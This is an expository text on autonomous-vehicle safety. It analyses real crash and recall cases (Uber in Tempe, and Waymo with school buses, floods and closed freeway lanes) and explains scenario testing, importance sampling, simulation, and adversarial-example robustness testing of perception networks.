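Liu and Feng observe that people learn to drive in less than 100 hours because they already know a lot about the world. Foundation models, large networks trained on very broad collections of data, might give a car some of the same advantage. A vision-language model, which learns from images and text together, may have learned about burning vehicles and costumed pedestrians from the internet long before any test car encounters them. This knowledge would let the car handle whole groups of hazards it has never met on the road. In 2024, Liu and Feng considered such models promising but warned that they sometimes produce false information.

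Newer models lost less accuracy than older ones on the rebuilt ImageNet test, which is some evidence that broader training helps with unfamiliar images. But this result is weak evidence about hazards that occur once in a billion miles.

Developers and researchers working with the newer models have not said that the problem of rare hazards is solved. Schmidt and colleagues wrote in 2025 that coping with the open world remains a major challenge despite foundation models. Waymo was already using a vision-language component when it said that finding every edge case on the road was impossible. Its reduction in injury crashes was about the same over its newer miles as over its earlier ones, but this is weak evidence about perception because the figures include crashes that other drivers caused and Waymo's service was growing at the same time. Koopman thinks that an acceptable level of remaining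 risk is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. This is an experienced engineer's opinion about a fast-moving technology, and he offers no count of hazards to support it.

A developer could measure the effect of a larger model by running the old and new networks on the same recorded miles. The hazards that the old network encountered exactly once are the best available sample of the hazards it has not yet encountered. If the new network handles half of this sample correctly without having been trained on those recordings, it will probably handle about half of the unseen hazards. A lower failure total would be less informative, because the new network may only have learned to handle common hazards, which the engineers would have found and fixed anyway.

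## Examining failures that appeared after long driving experience

Waymo's driverless cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA. Over the next sixteen months, they drove past stopped school buses, into a flooded street and into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. Nobody has reported an injury from these failures, so they don't count toward Waymo's injury crash rate, which remains far below that of human drivers. Recall filings and federal investigations describe the failures in enough detail to show what the long driving record had not revealed.

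Anyone studying such an incident has to establish what the car did and which part of the system failed. They should also find out how far the same software had driven in similar conditions, whether engineers could have foreseen the situation, and whether the repair worked.

### Tracing a failure to part of the system

"Failed to stop for a school bus" describes what a car did, but not why. The detector may have missed the bus or its flashing lights. The software may have recognised the bus but wrongly predicted what it would do next, or the planner may have chosen a bad action despite a correct world model.

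One way to find which part of the system failed is to correct one part's output, on paper or in simulation, and check whether the rest of the system would then have acted safely. The planner is at fault if the car would have done the same thing with a correct world model, and perception is at fault if a correct label would have been enough to make the car act safely. Often any one of several corrections would have prevented the harm, and in those cases it is misleading to name a single cause.

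As a rough test, a situation was foreseeable if traffic law or a standard road sign already deals with it, because someone thought of it long before the car was built.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

The fullest account of the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's own data. At about 10 p.m., Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk, while the test car approached at about 44 miles per hour. The table shows how the software labelled her and where it expected her to go.

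| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
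| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for that kind of object, so it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It gave an object labelled "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. It also discarded the earlier positions each time the label changed, and so treated the object as new each time.

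The car had enough time to stop. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, reaching that rate over 1.4 seconds. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44 miles per hour needs about 42 metres to stop. The NTSB's speeds imply that the car was still about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash. At that moment the software predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane. One second later the car was 28 metres away and could no longer stop within those limits.

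The software identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back the brakes for one second, a delay Uber had added because false alarms might cause needless hard braking. By then, the permitted braking could not prevent the collision, and the design did not allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The human operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

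Perception clearly failed, since the software's label for Herzberg was wrong and kept changing. But if the tracker had kept her earlier positions, they would have shown her moving sideways towards the car's lane, regardless of the label. An attentive operator would also probably have had time to react. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Volvo's own emergency braking switched off automatically whenever Uber's system drove. In simulations that assumed ideal sensors, it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

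Uber's fleet had already driven this route about 50,000 times. The situation was easy to foresee, because people often cross between crosswalks and Arizona has laws about it. Yet the NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalkers. The software could predict such a crossing from a person's speed, but only if it kept labelling that person a pedestrian. Earlier crashes did little to reveal this weakness, because in 33 of the 37 crashes and other incidents that Uber recorded over the previous year and a half, another vehicle had hit the test car.

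After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's claim that the new version would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. From that distance, the car could have stopped with less than half the braking that the old software allowed. The claim is plausible, but handling a known crash correctly doesn't show that the software would handle someone pushing a shopping trolley or riding in an unusual wheelchair.

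### School buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. Education Week (2026) quoted Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that the company's cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced its school-bus problem to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which it deployed broadly in mid-September. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, so a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on while the stop arm was still out.

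The detector had therefore found the bus, and the car had initially slowed or stopped for it. The error was in prediction, and the planner then prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped. Correcting either the prediction or the priority would have prevented the illegal pass. Waymo changed the priority so that its cars would stay stopped for a bus even if they seemed to be in the way.

The 100 million miles driven before the release could not have exposed a fault that the release introduced. When NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025, it inferred from Waymo's mileage that earlier incidents were likely. That may also be right, because Waymo's engineers found the August fault while analysing "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, which suggests that some cars had already been passing them for other reasons.

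Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. The fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, so it received roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. If the cars met at least 2,000 school buses a week, they received less than one citation per thousand encounters. The true failure rate was probably higher, since police don't witness every offence.

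Such a failure may be uncommon, but school-bus stops are not rare, and engineers did not need a long road test to think of them. They could have simulated thousands of these stops before the release, which would probably have exposed the fault if the simulations included the kind of bus behaviour that the new predictions got wrong.

Waymo installed the repair between 5 and 17 November. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) reported Peña's statement that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect. By then Austin's school district had reported 19 incidents, including one in which a student had just passed in front of the car and was still crossing the road. The district said five of the 19 happened after Waymo told it about the update, The Washington Times reported. These five are weak evidence against the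 repair because the district was writing on 20 November, three days after the installation ended, and some of the cars may still have been running the old software when the incidents happened.

A later incident cannot be explained that way. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident, which occurred in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote employee in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The employee answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software had not determined what was in front of the car, and the employee made a mistake. Even a perfect repair of the August fault might not have prevented this incident.

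In November 2026, NHTSA began a formal review of whether the repair was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that the review covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the repair was complete. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency also wants to identify the causes of the later incidents. This is necessary because the January case shows that cars can pass a bus for a different reason from the one Waymo repaired.

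Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. This is useful evidence because a common situation tests a repair many times. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. At 2,000 encounters a week, that would take less than two weeks, while showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take 15 weeks. But some failures may have gone unrecorded, and schools were on holiday for part of the period.

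### Flood water the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept it away. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected "potentially untraversable" water and continued at reduced speed, which suggests that the detector did not mistake deep water for wet asphalt.

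This points mainly to a planning failure, because the planner had received a warning and still did not stop. Perception may also have contributed, since the word "potentially" suggests that the software had not established whether the car could get through. A better depth estimate might have saved the car, and requiring it to stop until the software had ruled out deep water would have saved it too.

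By then Waymo's cars had driven roughly 200 million miles without a human driver. That total does not show how many flooded, fast roads they had encountered, which would be a more relevant figure. Unlike the school-bus fault, this one apparently did not come from a recent update, since the recall covers systems going back to March 2022. NHTSA's record of the recall describes "additional" restrictions after the incident, which implies that Waymo already knew of the hazard and kept its cars away from some places at risk of flooding.

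The interim repair extended these restrictions by changing the cars' maps and weather-related controls. This narrows the ODD but does not change what a car does if it reaches a flooded road anyway. Waymo was still working on a final remedy as of its May filing. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas that month because its cars were entering flooded streets.

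### Closed freeway lanes

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reports that its cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times within six weeks. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' response to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

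The six Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure signs, which is a perception failure. For the seven in California, Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or done both. The second is a planning error. Waymo's filing does not break down the seven cars by cause.

These zones are routine on freeways, and road crews mark them with signs and cones that drivers are supposed to understand at speed. But Waymo's driverless cars started using California freeways only in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis*. Nearly all of the company's earlier miles in the state therefore gave little evidence of how the cars would respond to a closed freeway lane.

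The cars also failed in groups, with all 13 entries on just three dates. Cars with the same software are likely to respond in the same way to the same cones, so it would be wrong to count 13 separate weaknesses or to treat each car as an independent risk. If a human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver may well read it correctly, whereas cars in a fleet can enter the same closed lane one after another.

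Waymo's June update helped its cars recognize construction zones better, made them slow down when they might be in one, and changed the planner's priorities. The company also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

The failures returned in November. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three cars entered a construction zone on 5 November and that another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles slowing traffic the next day. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company suspended freeway rides everywhere. The June repair may have reduced the number of entries into construction zones, but to judge that, we would need to know how many zones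 the cars handled correctly before and after it.

On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall for closed freeway lanes. It was still developing the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo filed a separate recall the same day after a collision at an intersection. Its car had been following a police officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. As in Tempe, the right action seems to have depended on information from a few moments earlier. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet.

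### The woman under the Cruise car

The 2023 crash in San Francisco, in which another vehicle threw a woman into the path of a Cruise taxi, is a better example of a rare event. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* recounts that the taxi braked hard and stopped with her underneath, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over to the side of the road.

A test set of street images would almost certainly not have contained this case. Even millions of images from ordinary driving would include few people trapped under the car carrying the camera, and road-facing cameras may not show a person there at all. The images would also have left untested the car's decision to move again after a collision, which caused the dragging. To test that decision, engineers need a sequence of events, either in simulation or on a track with a dummy.

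Engineers would have been unlikely to think of the extraordinary sequence of events that left the woman under the car in San Francisco. But an engineer reviewing the pull-over manoeuvre could have asked what would happen if someone were under the car, whether that person had fallen, been thrown there or been run over. The danger of driving off would then have been obvious.

In November 2025 a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo car. The car braked but ran over his foot at 4 miles per hour and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars more cautious about moving after a crash because of what happened to Cruise. A rule never to move after a collision would have prevented the woman in San Francisco from being dragged, but it would have kept the teenager trapped. To respond correctly in both cases, a car has to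 detect where the person is, which is again a perception problem.

### Repairing a whole fleet at once

Developers can reasonably reply that a software repair can reach every affected car, while a fine for passing a school bus teaches at most one human driver. Waymo installed its school-bus repair in all 3,067 affected cars in under two weeks, and its June construction update took about as long. Waymo also detected the first known school-bus failure through its own monitoring, although that failure did not lead to a citation.

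Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. In the January incident in Austin, five other vehicles illegally passed the same bus, four of them while the Waymo car was still waiting. Waymo's claim to outperform human drivers around school buses may therefore be true. To support it, the company would need to publish the number of illegal passes per encounter for its cars and for human drivers. Its safety board looked at human rates before deciding on the recall, so at least some of the data exist.

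Waymo's serious crashes also look different from these failures. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 72 of them, somebody else ran into the Waymo car, most often from behind. The review found only one case in which a moving Waymo hit a person or vehicle and might have been partly responsible. In that crash, near a school in Santa Monica, the car hit a child after braking from 17 to 6 miles per hour. The car evidently responded to the child, so the main question is whether it should have been driving more slowly at drop-off time.

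Most of the other possible mistakes involved too much caution. In October 2025, for example, a car that was not approved for freeways entered one near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in a traffic lane. A driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The car was on the freeway because of a routing error, so better pedestrian detection would not have prevented the crash.

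The review supports Waymo's claim that its cars cause few injuries. It is weaker evidence that they have no other dangerous faults, because a review of serious crashes leaves out a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child. In most of Uber's earlier crashes, too, other drivers hit its cars, though Uber's fleet had operators at the wheel and no safety record comparable to Waymo's.

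Updating a whole fleet can also spread a new fault to thousands of cars. Developers can limit this by installing an update in a few cars first, but then they collect evidence more slowly. If a fault appears once in a thousand school-bus encounters and the fleet has 2,000 a week, a tenth of the fleet would take five weeks, on average, to produce one failure. Waymo took about four weeks to deploy its August release broadly, and the first known failure came on 22 September, after most of the cars had the new software.

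## Searching for corner cases on purpose

Developers can stage a rare situation on a closed track, build it in a simulator or create it by altering a recording of an ordinary drive, rather than wait for it to happen on the road. They can then test a car a hundred times in an afternoon on a hazard it would meet once in 10 billion miles of traffic.

Such tests help engineers find faults. Estimating a failure rate from them is harder, because the tester has to know how often each situation occurs in real traffic, and the staged version has to affect the car as the real one would.

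### From a catalogue of scenarios to a failure rate

A scenario catalogue lists situations, such as a car cutting in or a child running out between parked cars, with speeds and distances that testers can vary. Testing gives a chance of failure per scenario, which the tester can convert into a rate per mile:

failures per mile = Σ (occurrences of scenario i per mile) × (chance of failure in scenario i)

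Suppose a car meets a sharp cut-in once every 1,000 miles and crashes in one of every 100,000 cut-ins. Cut-ins then cause one crash per 100 million miles, and by the rule of three, a tester would need 300 million miles without such a crash to show that the rate is no higher. The tester could instead measure separately how often cut-ins occur and how often they cause a crash. About 100,000 miles of recorded traffic would contain about 100 cut-ins, enough to estimate their frequency to within 20%, and testing the crash rate per cut-in would take about 300,000 simulated cut-ins without a crash. This approach requires far fewer miles because dangerous conditions are much more common than crashes.

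However, the sum leaves out every situation missing from the catalogue. Crash records are one source of scenarios, as in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025), but they mostly show where people crash. A network may have weaknesses people don't share, like the early system that had trouble with yellow clothing. The chance of failure per scenario can also change with a software update or new surroundings, as *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report failure rates from generated scenarios without showing that they reflect real-world outcomes.

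### Drawing dangerous conditions more often

Most cut-ins are harmless, so testers need fewer runs if they concentrate on the dangerous ones. Importance sampling lets them do this and still estimate the failure rate.

Suppose a simulated car fails once in 10 million runs. A tester needs 100 failures to estimate that rate to within 20%, which takes a billion runs. If the simulator draws the dangerous conditions 1,000 times as often as they occur in traffic, the car fails about once in 10,000 runs, so a million runs produce 100 failures. The tester counts each one as 1/1,000 of a failure, because its conditions came up 1,000 times too often. The weighted total is 0.1 failures in a million runs, which matches the true rate of one in 10 million.

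In general, let P(x) be the probability of a run x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the simulator. After n runs, the estimate is

failure rate ≈ (1/n) Σ P(x)/q(x), summed over the runs that end in failure

It is correct on average if q(x) is above zero for every run that could happen in traffic and end in failure.

The method gives a wrong estimate when the tester overlooks a way the car can fail. Suppose half of the car's failures happen in low sun, which the tester did not consider dangerous. If the simulator never samples low sun, the estimate settles at one failure in 20 million runs, which is half the true rate. Extra runs reduce the random error in the estimate but don't correct this bias.

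If the simulator draws low sun about as often as it occurs in traffic, the estimate is correct on average but usually misleading. A million runs have a 5% chance of including a low-sun failure, so 95% of such tests again give about one in 20 million. In the other 5%, a single low-sun failure counts as much as 1,000 other failures and raises the estimate to about ten times the true rate. A tester might be tempted to discard that failure as an outlier, even though it is the only sign that the search has missed something.

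Computers can learn where to search for failures, but they can still miss some. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), a statistical model learned a failure region for a small drone, but the region left out some of the points where the drone failed.

P(x) can also be wrong. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) points out that simulators almost always vary physical conditions independently. If a slippery road, late braking and poor visibility each occur in 1% of runs, such a simulator will combine all three once in a million runs. In real traffic, a rainstorm can cause all three at once, so the true frequency could be hundreds of times higher.

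### Traffic trained to cause crashes

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated traffic to find dangerous moments. The simulated cars normally drove like the people recorded in two large Michigan datasets. Every tenth of a second, each car could change lanes or choose one of 31 accelerations. A neural network set the probability that one car near the test vehicle would make a dangerous move, such as cutting in, while the others continued to drive normally. Because the researchers knew this probability, they could calculate the weight of every crash.

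Crashes were too rare for the network to learn from, so the researchers discarded the moments when the other cars' moves could hardly affect the risk of a crash. This removed more than 99% of the moments.

They also found that a network trained on its own attempts can underestimate the crash rate. If it never makes a manoeuvre that would cause a crash, it never learns that the crash is possible, and training can also steer it away from crashes that are hard to evaluate. To avoid this, they collected the training data with a fixed rule that made a dangerous move 1% of the time.

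On a simulated 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million runs with ordinary testing and 91,000 with the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The test car crashed once in roughly 310 runs with the trained traffic, compared with once in 6.3 million in ordinary testing. After weighting, the two estimates of the crash rate agreed. This agreement is a useful but not very precise check of the method, because the 234 million ordinary runs used for comparison would have produced only about 37 crashes.

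The researchers claim that the method makes testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The 100,000 figure comes from tests on two tracks in Michigan, where a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running the open-source driving software Autoware drove among virtual cars. They needed 156 tests on a highway loop and 117 on an urban course, and calculated that ordinary testing would have taken more than 20 million on each. But even the accelerated method would have required around 10,000 loops with the original traffic model, so they simplified the model for the track, and the Lincoln's crash rate applies to that simplified traffic.

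The Lincoln received the virtual cars' positions by radio. The researchers also drew these cars into its camera images, but its planner used the radio messages, so a detector that missed every car would not have changed the crash rate. Feng said the method would help validate "the intelligence of safety-critical autonomous systems" (Michigan Engineering, 2023). The results support this for planning around other vehicles but provide no evidence about perception. The study mentions adding weather later.

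More recent work has moved from open-source software to a commercial product. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a planner for self-driving trucks with its developer, Torc Robotics. Their simulator added errors to the truck's estimate of another vehicle's position as that vehicle cut in. The truck never collided in 2,000 random runs, which shows with 95% confidence only that it would fail less than once in about 670 runs. A program that had learned which errors lead to collisions caused a collision in 95% of its 300 runs, but it tended to repeat a single pattern. Another method used a generative model to produce more varied and more probable errors, and it caused nine collisions in 300 runs. The truck's brakes could not have prevented four of these, and the researchers attributed the other five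 to the planner.

Neither percentage is the truck's failure rate, because the researchers did not weight the collisions by how often such errors would occur. They also did not measure a real detector's errors, but assumed that position errors along the road would typically be 1 metre plus 2% of the distance to the other vehicle. A planner that passes such a test is safe as long as perception stays within the assumed limits, but a detector that loses the other vehicle completely for two seconds is outside them.

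### Testing the detector itself

To test perception in simulation, developers need simulated sensor data that the network responds to as it would to data from a real street. Data that look realistic to a person may not be good enough, since details that people hardly notice can change the network's output.

Closed tracks avoid this problem because the car uses its real sensors, for example to detect a dummy pedestrian. But staging each run takes time, and 300 runs without a miss show only that the detector misses the dummy less than 1% of the time. Track tests may be more useful for checking a simulator, by running the same scene on the track and in the simulator. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) similarly uses a few trials on a real system to predict failures that exhaustive simulation misses because its model of the system is inadequate.

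Developers can also select real images that target the network's expected weaknesses. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) start with a kind of defect, such as a missing combination of conditions, and measure how well the test set covers it. They add images where coverage is poor, check whether the network does worse on them, then repeat the process for another kind of defect.

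One of Sahu and Carlan's measures counts combinations of a few conditions at a time. Four conditions with ten variants each form only 600 pairs, and a well-chosen set of 100 images could in principle include every pair. Those images could still miss a fault that appears only when three conditions occur together. In trials with a stop-sign recogniser and a network that marks railway tracks, scores fell on the enlarged test sets, so the added images had exposed weaknesses. Because the tester chose these images for their difficulty, the new score is not a failure rate. Sahu and Carlan acknowledge that many inputs remain untested and recommend a filter that restricts the network's output when an input is unfamiliar.

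### Replaying and rendering recorded drives

Engineers can test new software by replaying real sensor data from a recorded drive. This works well as long as the car does what it did in the recording. If the new software brakes earlier, the other cars won't react, and the recorded images will show the street from the wrong position.

Even the way a developer stores recordings can affect test results. In *A Structured Analysis of the Video Degradation Effects*, Berger (2021) ran an older pedestrian detector on 1,026 street images and on compressed copies of them. The detector matched 68.8% of the labels in the originals and 72% to 74% in the best compressed copies, so a developer who tested it only on those copies would have overestimated its performance on the originals. In grey-scale copies it matched 59% to 64%.

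Engineers can show a recorded street from a new position by training a neural network to reconstruct the scene in three dimensions and then rendering images from it. Lindström, Hess and colleagues ran three detectors trained on real images on 111 recorded scenes and on rendered copies from the same viewpoints (*Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, 2024). The table gives their mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. The last column shows how closely each detector's output on the real and rendered images agreed.

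| Detector | Real images | Rendered images | Drop | Agreement (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58% | 46 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 48% | 55 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24% | 77 |

These were fairly easy conditions. The researchers left out night scenes and heavy rain because no rendering method for driving could handle lens flare and water spray. Their method also treated every road user as a rigid object, which is inaccurate for pedestrians.

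Additional training on images with typical rendering errors reduced BEVFormer's drop to 14%, but lowered its performance on real images by about one point and PETR's by seven. A developer who retrains a network this way has to put the retrained version in the car, because otherwise the simulation has tested a different network. Moving the virtual camera two metres sideways reduced BEVFormer's agreement from 77 to about 60. Part of this drop may reflect the unusual view rather than poor rendering, but a car that swerves in an emergency will also have an unusual view.

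*NeuroNCAP* (2024) found a much smaller gap. One driving network detected objects practically as well in rendered images as in real ones, and another lost about three points. But the test covered only 14 sequences and used a more forgiving score, half of which depends on how accurately the network describes the objects it finds. BEVFormer lost about six points on the same score in the larger study, so the two results are closer than they first appear. The gap seems to depend on the network and the scene, so a developer has to measure it for the network in the car.

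A simulator also has to imitate the right sensors. *DriveE2E* (2025) reports that detectors can lose accuracy when moved from one set of recordings to another made with different cameras, even if both sets are real.

### Generated streets

Generative models can produce scenes that no test car has recorded. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a simulator based on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's model for generating interactive environments. Waymo calls the simulator a "World Model", but it generates the car's surroundings and is separate from the car's own record of them. Engineers can replay a drive along a new route, rearrange the road and the traffic, or describe a scene in words. The simulator produces camera and lidar data. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi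 Rollout* (2026), the company expects the simulator to help it expand its service to more markets.

Other developers and researchers are building similar tools. A survey, *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026), describes several, including GAIA-2, which can generate views for several cameras at once. *DriveCtrl* (2026) turns a conventional simulator's output into photorealistic video and keeps the labels for every frame. *NeuralSRender* (2026) gives some evidence that this kind of conversion helps with training. A detector trained on converted video scored 40.6 on real images, compared with 35.1 for one trained on the simulator's original pictures. This result doesn't show that a network trained on real data will respond normally to generated data, which a safety test requires.

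Waymo's announcement gives no figures on this question, but researchers from Waymo and other institutions had studied it with an earlier generator. In *Drive&Gen*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a driving network real videos and generated versions with the same road layout and traffic. The average error in its planned path was 0.75 with the real videos and 0.86 with the generated ones. For each scene, they also compared ten paths planned from the real video with ten planned from the generated one. In about 70% of scenes, a statistical test found no difference between the two groups beyond what chance could explain.

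Perfectly faithful video would pass this test in about 95% of scenes, with the other 5% failing by chance. Passing is weak evidence that the generated video is faithful. When the generator ran without the positions of other road users, 55% of scenes still passed, presumably because the planned path often didn't depend on them. A common measure of video realism did even worse, giving almost the same score with and without this information. The generated videos were only 128 pixels wide and lasted less than two seconds, so newer generators may do much better.

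Nobody can make this comparison for the rarest scenes, because it needs a real recording of the same situation. Developers generate scenes with elephants on roads, for example, because they have hardly any recordings of them. If a detector misses a generated elephant, the network may be at fault, or the generator may have produced unrealistic lidar data. If it detects the elephant, a real one might still produce different sensor data. The evidence for trusting such scenes comes from how well the simulator does in ordinary ones.

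### Hazards that nobody generated

Being able to generate a hazard doesn't guarantee that the car can handle it. Waymo's examples in February included a flooded suburban street, and about ten weeks later one of its cars drove into the flood in San Antonio. The company has not said whether it had simulated a similar road. But the failure was mainly in planning, so even a simulator with crude images might have revealed it.

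Most of the failures described in the previous section involved situations that belong in any good catalogue of test situations, so deliberate testing could probably have exposed many of them in a tiny fraction of the miles. Deliberate testing is also a good way to look for systemic faults.

A claim about very rare failures also needs an estimate of what the catalogue leaves out, and the simulator can't supply one. Developers could get it by freezing the catalogue and then checking whether it already includes each new kind of failure that appears on the road. If it included 45 of the next 50, it would cover roughly 90% of the kinds that keep appearing, with a 95% interval from about 78% to 97%. The remaining 10% would be hazards that neither the engineers nor their generator had produced, and the 50 failures would have to come from actual driving.

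## Testing perception with adversarial examples

Testers can also search for failures without a catalogue of situations. They take an image that a network labels correctly and use the network's weights to calculate which small change would most increase its error. If the network mislabels the changed image, that image is an adversarial example. The test is cheap and requires no driving, but its results are easy to misread.

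In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues discovered that changes too small for people to notice could make a network mislabel an image. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation that still helps in interpreting test results. An image consists of thousands of numbers, and thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large effect if they all push the network's answer in the same direction.

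### How tiny changes add up

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, green and blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 inputs. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "pedestrian" if the total is above zero. Every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and the inputs run from 0 to 1. The tester may change each input by at most 8/255, or about 0.03, which is hard to notice.

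To lower the score as far as possible, the tester lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. The total shift is

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

If the changes are just as large but go up or down at random, most of them cancel out. The typical shift then grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

The worst change therefore moves the score about 55 times as far as a typical random one. Random noise would reach a tenth of the worst shift only about once in 70 million images, and would practically never reach half of it, so ordinary driving hardly ever produces such inputs, however far a car goes. The ratio also grows with image size, and would be about 2,500 for the 6.2 million inputs of a high-definition camera frame.

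A deep network is not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that over such small changes it behaves almost as if it were.

### Following the gradient

In a deep network, no single weight shows whether brightening a pixel will help or harm. Testers find out by reversing the training procedure: they keep the weights fixed, work out how the loss changes with each input, and adjust the image to increase it. The standard method, as Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe it, repeats this step:

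δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ, y)))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label and δ the change so far. The gradient ∇L shows, for each input, whether raising it would increase the loss L. The sign function keeps only the direction, α is the step size, and "clip" keeps every entry of δ between −8/255 and 8/255. For the linear classifier, one large step would find the worst change. A network's gradient shifts as the image changes, so testers take many small steps. Bartoldson and colleagues used 40 in one test.

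Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still labels correctly after this search. Images that it mislabels before any change count as failures too. The figure is an upper bound, because a better search might find a harmful change that this one missed, and only a mathematical proof could rule that out. It applies only to one kind of change and one limit on its size, so a robust accuracy quoted without them means little.

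### The best scores so far

Researchers compare robust networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. It tests them with AutoAttack, a set of four searches for adversarial examples, one of which needs no gradient. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's results with those of ordinary networks. The table shows the most robust network on each of three collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny images in 10 and 100 categories.

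| Test set | Largest change per input | Robust accuracy | Same network, unaltered images | Best ordinary network, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so unlisted ones may do better. The ImageNet test uses half the limit of the other two, which makes it easier.

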